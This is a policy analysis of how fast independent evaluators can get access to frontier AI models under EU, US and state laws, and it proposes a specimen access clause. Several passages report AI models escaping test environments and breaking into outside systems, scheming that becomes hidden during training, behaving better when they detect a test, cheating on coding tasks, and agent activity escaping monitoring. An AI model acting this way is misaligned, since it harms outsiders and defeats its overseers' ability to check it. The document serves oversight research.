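A researcher outside this system can still give the AI Office evidence. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. The researcher could report, for example, that a released model sabotages its users' work, but could not make the AI Office investigate it by a certain date.

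### Fines for refusing access

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to provide access for an evaluation as a separate ground for a fine. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, half the maximum under the DSA.

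Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in a sentence about calculating amounts, but it neither gives the Commission an express power to impose one nor sets a rate. The maximum fine is therefore the same whether access is 10 or 100 days late, although the Commission must consider how long the infringement lasted.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and steps in its investigation can restart that period, up to ten years in total in most cases. These limits protect the Commission's ability to punish a provider but do little for anyone who needs the results while the model is still in use.

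If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent infringement, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. A developer about to release its leading product could lose more money from the delay than from a fine.

### The first four months of enforcement

Under European Commission guidance, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use formal powers when these are not enough. Dialogues can resolve misunderstandings quickly, and engineers may explain more in a meeting than lawyers would in writing. But they have no legal time limit, so a provider that wants to delay has a reason to prolong them.

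The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that some of the questions concerned how companies allow independent external testing. The answers could let the Commission compare outside access across the industry for the first time, but it has not promised to publish them.

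By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about safety incidents, including how their practices had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories object that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92, or at least had not announced it.

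The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to answer one question at one company. If all 36 staff did nothing else, they could run about 14 projects of that size at once. But they also have to read the answers from more than 30 providers and follow up on incidents, so a few evaluations a year seems more realistic. Independent experts could add capacity, though the unit's staff would still have to choose and supervise them.

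### Models that are not yet on sale

It is unclear whether the Commission can demand access before a developer releases a model, when the findings could still affect that decision. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, based on concepts such as "placing on the market". A model that only its developer's staff use may not count as having been placed on the market.

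The Commission replies that a provider's duties cover the model's entire life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Other parts of the rules support this. A provider must tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will belong to the most advanced category, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an interim measure, which implies that it may act before the model is released.

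These arguments are stronger for the duty to manage risk than for the power to demand access, because Article 92 does not mention unreleased models. A developer could refuse access and force the matter into court, and might release and replace the model before the court ruled. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that a provider can similarly respond to restrictions on a model by saying it has shut that model down and now uses another. An access order that named a whole family of models, including successors, would be harder to escape this way.

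### The code of practice

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice describing how to meet them. Signing is voluntary. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access can include activations, the probabilities of possible next words, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means for a particular test.

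The code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most model evaluations, not as a fixed minimum, so a company could still argue that ten days were enough for a narrow test. The code also doesn't specify how long before release the 20 days should begin.

Companies can avoid external evaluation in two cases. The first is when a model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that this comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. These are a weak test of alignment, because two models can solve the same share of programming problems while only one of them lies about its failures. The second is when a company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few organisations do this work, so this may sometimes happen, but a company that starts looking two weeks before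 a release is partly responsible if it finds no one.

In both cases the company chooses the evaluator. The code's section on monitoring released models comes closer to giving independent researchers a right of access. Signatories promise to give a sufficient number of external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safety measures, and to publish criteria for assessing applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The company still decides each application, and the code sets no deadline for its answer.

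The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to a copy of the Commission's list posted on AI for Less Suffering. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the AI Act's duties but can show in another way that they do.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, and it must consider commitments under the code when it sets the amount. Breaking the code alone is not grounds for a fine. A researcher whose application goes unanswered can complain to the AI Office, but the code gives her no right she can enforce in court.

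### Federal measures in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government can get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement. The timing suits evaluation well because testing happens before the public can use the model, but 30 days is the maximum, so the government may get less time.

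The government has other ways to pressure developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice. Independent researchers gain nothing from this arrangement and can't easily judge it from outside. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

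Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each of them, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The other two proposals have further features that matter for access:

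- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer that delayed access would probably delay its own launch, so the approval requirement could work better than a fine.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028.

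Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Unlike the AI Act's fine, this penalty would grow with each day of delay, but a 30-day violation could cost up to $7.5 million, which is small for a company that earns billions.

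All of these measures mainly concern the government's access. Federal evaluators can protect the public without publishing anything, and they may have access to classified information that helps them design better tests. But outside researchers could not check the evaluators' work or ask questions the administration would prefer to avoid.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that none were involved, although admitting this publicly might embarrass it.

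SB 53 sets deadlines for developers to report safety incidents, but gives researchers no right to request information. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so information may reach outsiders through whistleblowers.

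New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A developer can meet a 72-hour deadline because it already has the facts and sends them to a single office. Setting up secure access for an evaluator takes longer and requires the developer and evaluator to cooperate. The state deadlines are therefore a better model for laws that require companies to disclose existing test results than for laws that let outsiders run new tests.

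### The laws compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Government only" means that independent researchers have no right to apply for access, even if the authority can hire them.

| Law or measure | Who gets in | To what | By when | Penalty for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4), for ChatGPT | Vetted researchers | Non-public data on systemic risks | 80 working days for the decision, then a date in each order | Up to 6% of turnover, plus daily penalties | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
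| DSA, Article 40(12), for ChatGPT | Eligible researchers | Publicly accessible data | "Without undue delay" | Same as above | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Government only | Documents and information | Date in each request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In use since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Government only, with experts it appoints | The model, possibly including weights | Date in each decision, which the Commission can extend | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force, no announced use |
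| EU code of practice | Evaluators the company accepts | Models before and after release | No start date, about 20 working days for most tests | None directly | Voluntary, most leading developers have signed |
| US executive order | Government only | Leading models before release | Up to 30 days before release | None in the framework | Voluntary, few public details |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Mainly government | Evaluations of advanced models | Before release under MONITOR, mostly 18 months after enactment under SAFE AI | Regulator could block dangerous models | Not law |
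| California, SB 53 | Nobody | Public summaries, with incident reports to the state | 15 days for most incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | Public safety information, with incident reports to the state | 72 hours for incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Applies from January 2027 |

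## Setting an access deadline for frontier AI models

The DSA's procedure for requesting non-public data can take 33 weeks, not counting the time to deliver the data. If a law on alignment evaluation used the same procedure, many models would no longer be available by the time evaluators could test them.

### Eight models in 33 weeks

Suppose such a law had applied in 2026, and an evaluator had asked to test Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of its release, 19 May. If everyone had used all the time available, the procedure would have ended on 7 January 2027.

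The table lists the general-purpose Gemini models that Google has made generally available since 19 May, except a cheaper "Lite" version. The dates come from Google's release notes, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. A model counts as replaced once Google automatically sends requests for it to a newer one.

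| Model | Released | Replaced | Days on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 8 October | 142 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Not yet | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 8 October | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Not yet | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 15 December (announced) | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Not yet | |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | Not yet | |
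| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Not yet | |

Google will have replaced at least three of the eight models before the evaluator gets access, including the one she asked for. A smoother procedure would not have saved her project. If Google had accepted the authority's first decision, which would have been due on 8 September, and taken 30 days to deliver, access would have begun on 8 October, the day Google replaced the model. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down 111 days later, one day before an authority would have had to decide on an application made at launch.

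Some models stay available longer. In mid-November, Google Cloud still offered Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview from February. It also listed 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash for business customers more than five weeks after Google had replaced them in its main service for programmers. Google can therefore choose to keep an old model running.

### Four designs on the same calendar

The next table applies four designs to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google described at its release as its most capable model for complex tasks. For evaluators approved in advance, the table assumes that the authority takes ten working days to decide on a project and the developer takes ten more to provide access. The period before release is 20 working days, the example in the EU's code of practice. The table leaves out public holidays.

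| Design | Access begins | Working days until Google replaces Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Request after release, with the DSA's limits | 3 June 2027 | None (access comes 170 days too late) |
| Evaluators approved in advance | 10 November 2026 | 25 |
| Standing interface for approved evaluators | 13 October 2026 | 45 |
| Fixed period before release | 15 September 2026 | 65, including 20 before release |

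### Requests after release

An evaluator who got access in June 2027 could finish a thorough study of Argon only if Google had kept the model. She might find a fault that later models had inherited, but she could not influence anyone's decision to use Argon.

This design burdens the developer least, because no release has to wait and staff deal with requests one at a time. But a developer could easily comply in form without providing the requested access. An evaluator could receive a working account for Argon, but after 15 December Google's service would send her requests to Carbon. If she didn't notice, she would publish Carbon's cheating rate as Argon's. According to Google Cloud, a request for a retired model on its platform typically returns an error. This is less convenient for customers but much safer for research. An access order should name the exact version and require the developer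 to confirm which version answered.

### Evaluators approved in advance

An authority could check an evaluator's independence, security and expertise once, then decide only whether each project is suitable. In the example, access to Argon starts on the day Carbon comes out. The evaluator has 25 working days before Google replaces Argon. That is enough for most evaluations by the code's standard, but her results arrive as customers are moving to the next model.

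*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually inside the developer's offices. The developer has to vet people and sign contracts, but it doesn't have to repeat this for every project. The paper notes that having agreements already in place also lets evaluators start sooner after an incident.

The main weakness of a deadline is that the developer may agree to a project and then narrow it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation involved three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI was not simply obstructive, since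 it had planned for two days and agreed to further visits when the researchers needed to clear up open questions. But Charnock and colleagues note that the researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had investigated. Under a law, the authority should approve the questions, and evaluators should be able to add new ones when they find something unexpected.

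### A standing interface

Approved evaluators could also have a permanent connection, like the one banks must provide to authorised firms. They could test Argon from the day of its release and run the same tests on Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon a few weeks later. This would show whether a problem was getting better or worse, which a single evaluation cannot do.

The developer would have to run and protect the interface all year. A stolen access key can remain valid for months, so the developer would need to make keys expire quickly and watch for unusual use. Developers already have much of the technology because they sell access to their models in the same way.

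An interface can work perfectly and still allow too few tests. If a coding task takes a model two hours, the 3,000 runs needed to detect rare cheating take 6,000 hours in total. An evaluator who can run ten tasks at once needs 25 days, while one who can run 100 at once needs two and a half. Even without refusing any requests, the developer could therefore keep an evaluator from finishing in four weeks by setting a low limit on simultaneous runs.

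It is also hard to choose one resource to guarantee. Goyal and colleagues varied three: access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the small neural network, or probe, that did the auditing. They trained probes with different combinations and compared the results:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access.
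- To detect a developer that had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to something else, access to internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first internal layer made a crucial difference, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly.
- For kinds of lies that the probe had not met in training, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

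These were simulations in which the researchers already knew the right answers, and a larger probe is not the same as more computing power for running a frontier model. The results still suggest that a law should set a minimum for each resource. They also leave room for negotiation, since a developer unwilling to give access to a model's internals can sometimes offer more queries instead.

### A fixed period before release

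This design is the only one of the four that lets an evaluator report a problem before the public can use the model. If she had had access to Argon from 15 September, she could have designed new tests, repeated the ones that failed for technical reasons and reported her findings to Google before 13 October.

The law should make a model's release conditional on evaluator access, but not on the evaluator's approval. If approval were required, a slow evaluator could block a product indefinitely, and a private organisation would hold a power that normally belongs to a regulator. If access starts three days late, the release moves back three days. This gives the developer a reason to provide access on time, without anyone having to prove a breach and collect a fine.

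The access period delays a model's release by up to four weeks if the model would otherwise have gone on sale as soon as it was finished. The delay is shorter if the developer runs its own tests during the same weeks. The period should start when evaluators can use the model, not on a date counted back from the planned launch, because planned dates are uncertain. Google expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that it had still not been released.

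A developer could satisfy this rule with an early version that differs from the one it releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that all but the most basic third-party audits check that the model examined is the one the company deploys. A rule that applied only to general releases could also miss a model if the developer called its launch a "preview", as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro.

The terms must also be public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the American left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. While the framework's terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government gets the full 30 days before a release or only three, or whether it can do anything useful in that time.

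Combining these designs would work best. The fixed period gives evaluators a chance to influence the release, and the interface lets them keep testing the model afterwards. Both depend on approving evaluators in advance, because an authority that started vetting them when a model was ready would use up most of the 20 days.

### How often others want evaluators to look

Most published proposals specify how often someone should examine a company, not how soon an evaluator should get access to a particular model. Illinois' SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. An annual audit suits company procedures, which change slowly, but Google could release and replace three models between audits.

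*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes varying the timing of audits by what is being examined. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents when they happen, and monitor the behaviour of deployed models automatically. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Even that interval is long for individual models, as Google released five of the eight models in the table between 1 September and 30 November.

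Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside reviewers "ongoing access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised access like an employee's. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also begun discussing a common standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay in which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Such a body could set up tests faster than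 a government, but if developers controlled its board, they would still be choosing their own evaluators.

### Duties that a date can't replace

Other scientists can't repeat an evaluation if the model no longer exists. A developer only needs to store the old model and load it when an approved evaluator has booked time, not keep it running for everyone.

The law should also cover some checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model's tendency to scheme can increase during training and then stop being visible, so tests of the finished model may miss it. In an experiment they cite on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%. Checkpoints are fairly cheap to provide, and evaluators can test them while training continues.

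An evaluator needs to read the model's standing instructions, because they may forbid a task the model could otherwise complete. She also needs to know which tools the model had and how the developer produced any records it gives her. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had to ask how OpenAI had compiled its data, then request a more complete set of transcripts.

**Freedom to publish.** Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei has proposed a narrower limit. A company could remove security details, legally privileged material, commercial secrets and other people's confidential information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This is a reasonable rule if someone other than the company decides what counts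 as a commercial secret.

Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. Such a clause may persuade a hesitant company to volunteer, but it would defeat the purpose of a mandatory scheme, because companies would use it mainly when the findings were bad.

If researchers' access must begin a set period before a model's release, the requirement never takes effect for models that the developer plans to use only internally. Such models can still harm outsiders. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which models under test reached the internet through badly configured environments and got into other organisations' systems.

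Employees also rely on monitoring that outsiders can't examine through an ordinary interface. In its first assessment inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting made the company's system misclassify AI agents' activity, so much of it could escape monitoring. For internal models, the deadline should therefore run from the first day staff use the model for real work, and evaluators should be able to return at regular intervals.

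### Objections and replies

Developers worry that evaluators could steal a model's weights or lose them to hackers. Supervised interfaces and secure rooms at the company reduce both risks. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work on site in banks, with lockable rooms and read-only access to the banks' systems. On-site work is less convenient for evaluators and harder to arrange for a university team abroad, but it avoids sending powerful access keys over the internet.

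A version without safety training could also help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier paper on access. The law could require separate approval for such versions. Google already offers less restricted versions of Carbon and Neon to approved customers that defend against cyberattacks, and Neon's version became available five days after the ordinary model. Developers can therefore vet users and provide a riskier version quickly when they have a commercial reason.

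The concern about trade secrets is harder to answer. An evaluator who works at several companies may remember a good training method even if she takes no documents. US law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. A similar rule could stop evaluators from moving straight to a competitor, but it would make an already small profession less attractive. Companies also face a legal risk, because courts can order them to hand over outside experts' reports. Only the companies that cooperate take that risk under voluntary schemes, so a mandatory scheme would at least treat competitors equally.

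Slower releases are a real drawback, and four weeks is a long time for a model that stays on offer for nine weeks. The wait could also keep users on an older model with worse faults. An exception for urgent safety repairs would reduce this problem, provided evaluators could test the repaired model immediately afterwards. But incidents also cause delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and been very costly.

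Four weeks of access will achieve little if no qualified evaluators are available to use it. A 20-day period before each release would have given evaluators access to three unreleased Google models at the same time, from 21 October to 10 November. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, so basic audits of all eight Google models would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million. A large developer can easily afford this, but paying for audits doesn't produce experienced evaluators within a year. The paper recommends accrediting auditors at several levels, which would let less experienced teams start with simpler work.

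People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long warned about the risks of AI. Approving evaluators with different backgrounds would be better than excluding everyone with known opinions, since the people who have studied these risks longest usually have opinions about them.

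The most serious objection is that a rushed test may reassure people without good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a basic audit lasting a few weeks can't detect deliberate concealment, or abilities that appear only with skilled prompting. Even a developer's own tests can miss severe problems. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus that readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

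A longer access period would help, but no period is long enough to prove that a model is safe, so reports should state how rare a problem the test could have detected. An evaluator who saw no cheating in 300 runs could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model cheats in less than about 1% of similar runs. That result is useful to a company choosing a coding assistant but weak for one that plans to run the model a million times a day. Whether the law does more good than harm here depends largely on whether customers and journalists read about this limit as well as the headline result.

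### A specimen clause

The following clause combines advance approval, a period before release and a standing interface. The numbers are starting points that a legislature would need to test.

1. The authority approves evaluators for two years at a time. It decides within 60 working days of a complete application. Developers may comment on an applicant but may not veto one.
2. This clause covers every model above a capability threshold that the authority sets and reviews every six months.
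3. A developer must notify the authority 15 working days before the access period begins. Within ten working days, the authority selects up to three projects from approved evaluators.
4. Evaluators must have usable access for at least 20 working days before anyone outside the company can use the model, including in a preview. If access starts late or stops, the release moves back by the same number of working days.
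5. Access is usable if evaluators have the tools, documentation, speed and computing power that the approved project needs, and no less than the developer gives its own staff for similar tests.
6. If the developer materially changes the model during this period, evaluators must have the final version for at least five working days before release.
7. After release, approved evaluators may test the model through a standing interface until 12 months after the developer replaces it. The interface must identify the version that answers.
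8. If staff use a model for real work before its release, the developer must give evaluators access within 20 working days of the first use, and again every three months.
9. A developer may object to part of a project within five working days. The authority decides within five more. The undisputed part continues.
10. Evaluators may publish their findings after giving the developer ten working days to request redactions for security, trade secrets or other people's confidential information. The authority decides disputed requests within five working days. Evaluators may always disclose that something is missing and whether it affects their conclusions.
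11. For late access under points 7 and 8, the developer pays a penalty for each day from the original deadline.

Under this clause, a release of Argon on 13 October would have required Google to notify the authority by 25 August and open access by 15 September. Evaluators could have continued to test the model until 15 December 2027.

The clause would fail if the authority approved too few evaluators. Developers would open access on time, nobody would use it, and every release would go ahead with apparent legal approval. The authority should therefore publish how many access periods ended without a completed project.

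The deadline would also fail if the threshold for which models it covers became outdated. A threshold that was too low would cover dozens of minor models and overwhelm the evaluators, while one that was too high would miss a small model that could do what only the largest could do a year earlier.

If a country with few customers imposed a wait, developers might release their models elsewhere. The EU or the United States could impose one without losing access to the leading models for long, but a smaller country would probably have to join them or limit itself to testing after release.

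Evaluators could also receive everything the clause requires and still learn little, because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Realistic tasks and unannounced testing through ordinary customer accounts would make this less likely, but preventing it is a scientific problem that a legal deadline can't solve.

Finally, the clause gives the authority a great deal of power over who tests which model. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians could influence the choice of evaluators, they could steer lenient ones to a favoured company or hostile ones to another, and both companies would still have met the deadline.
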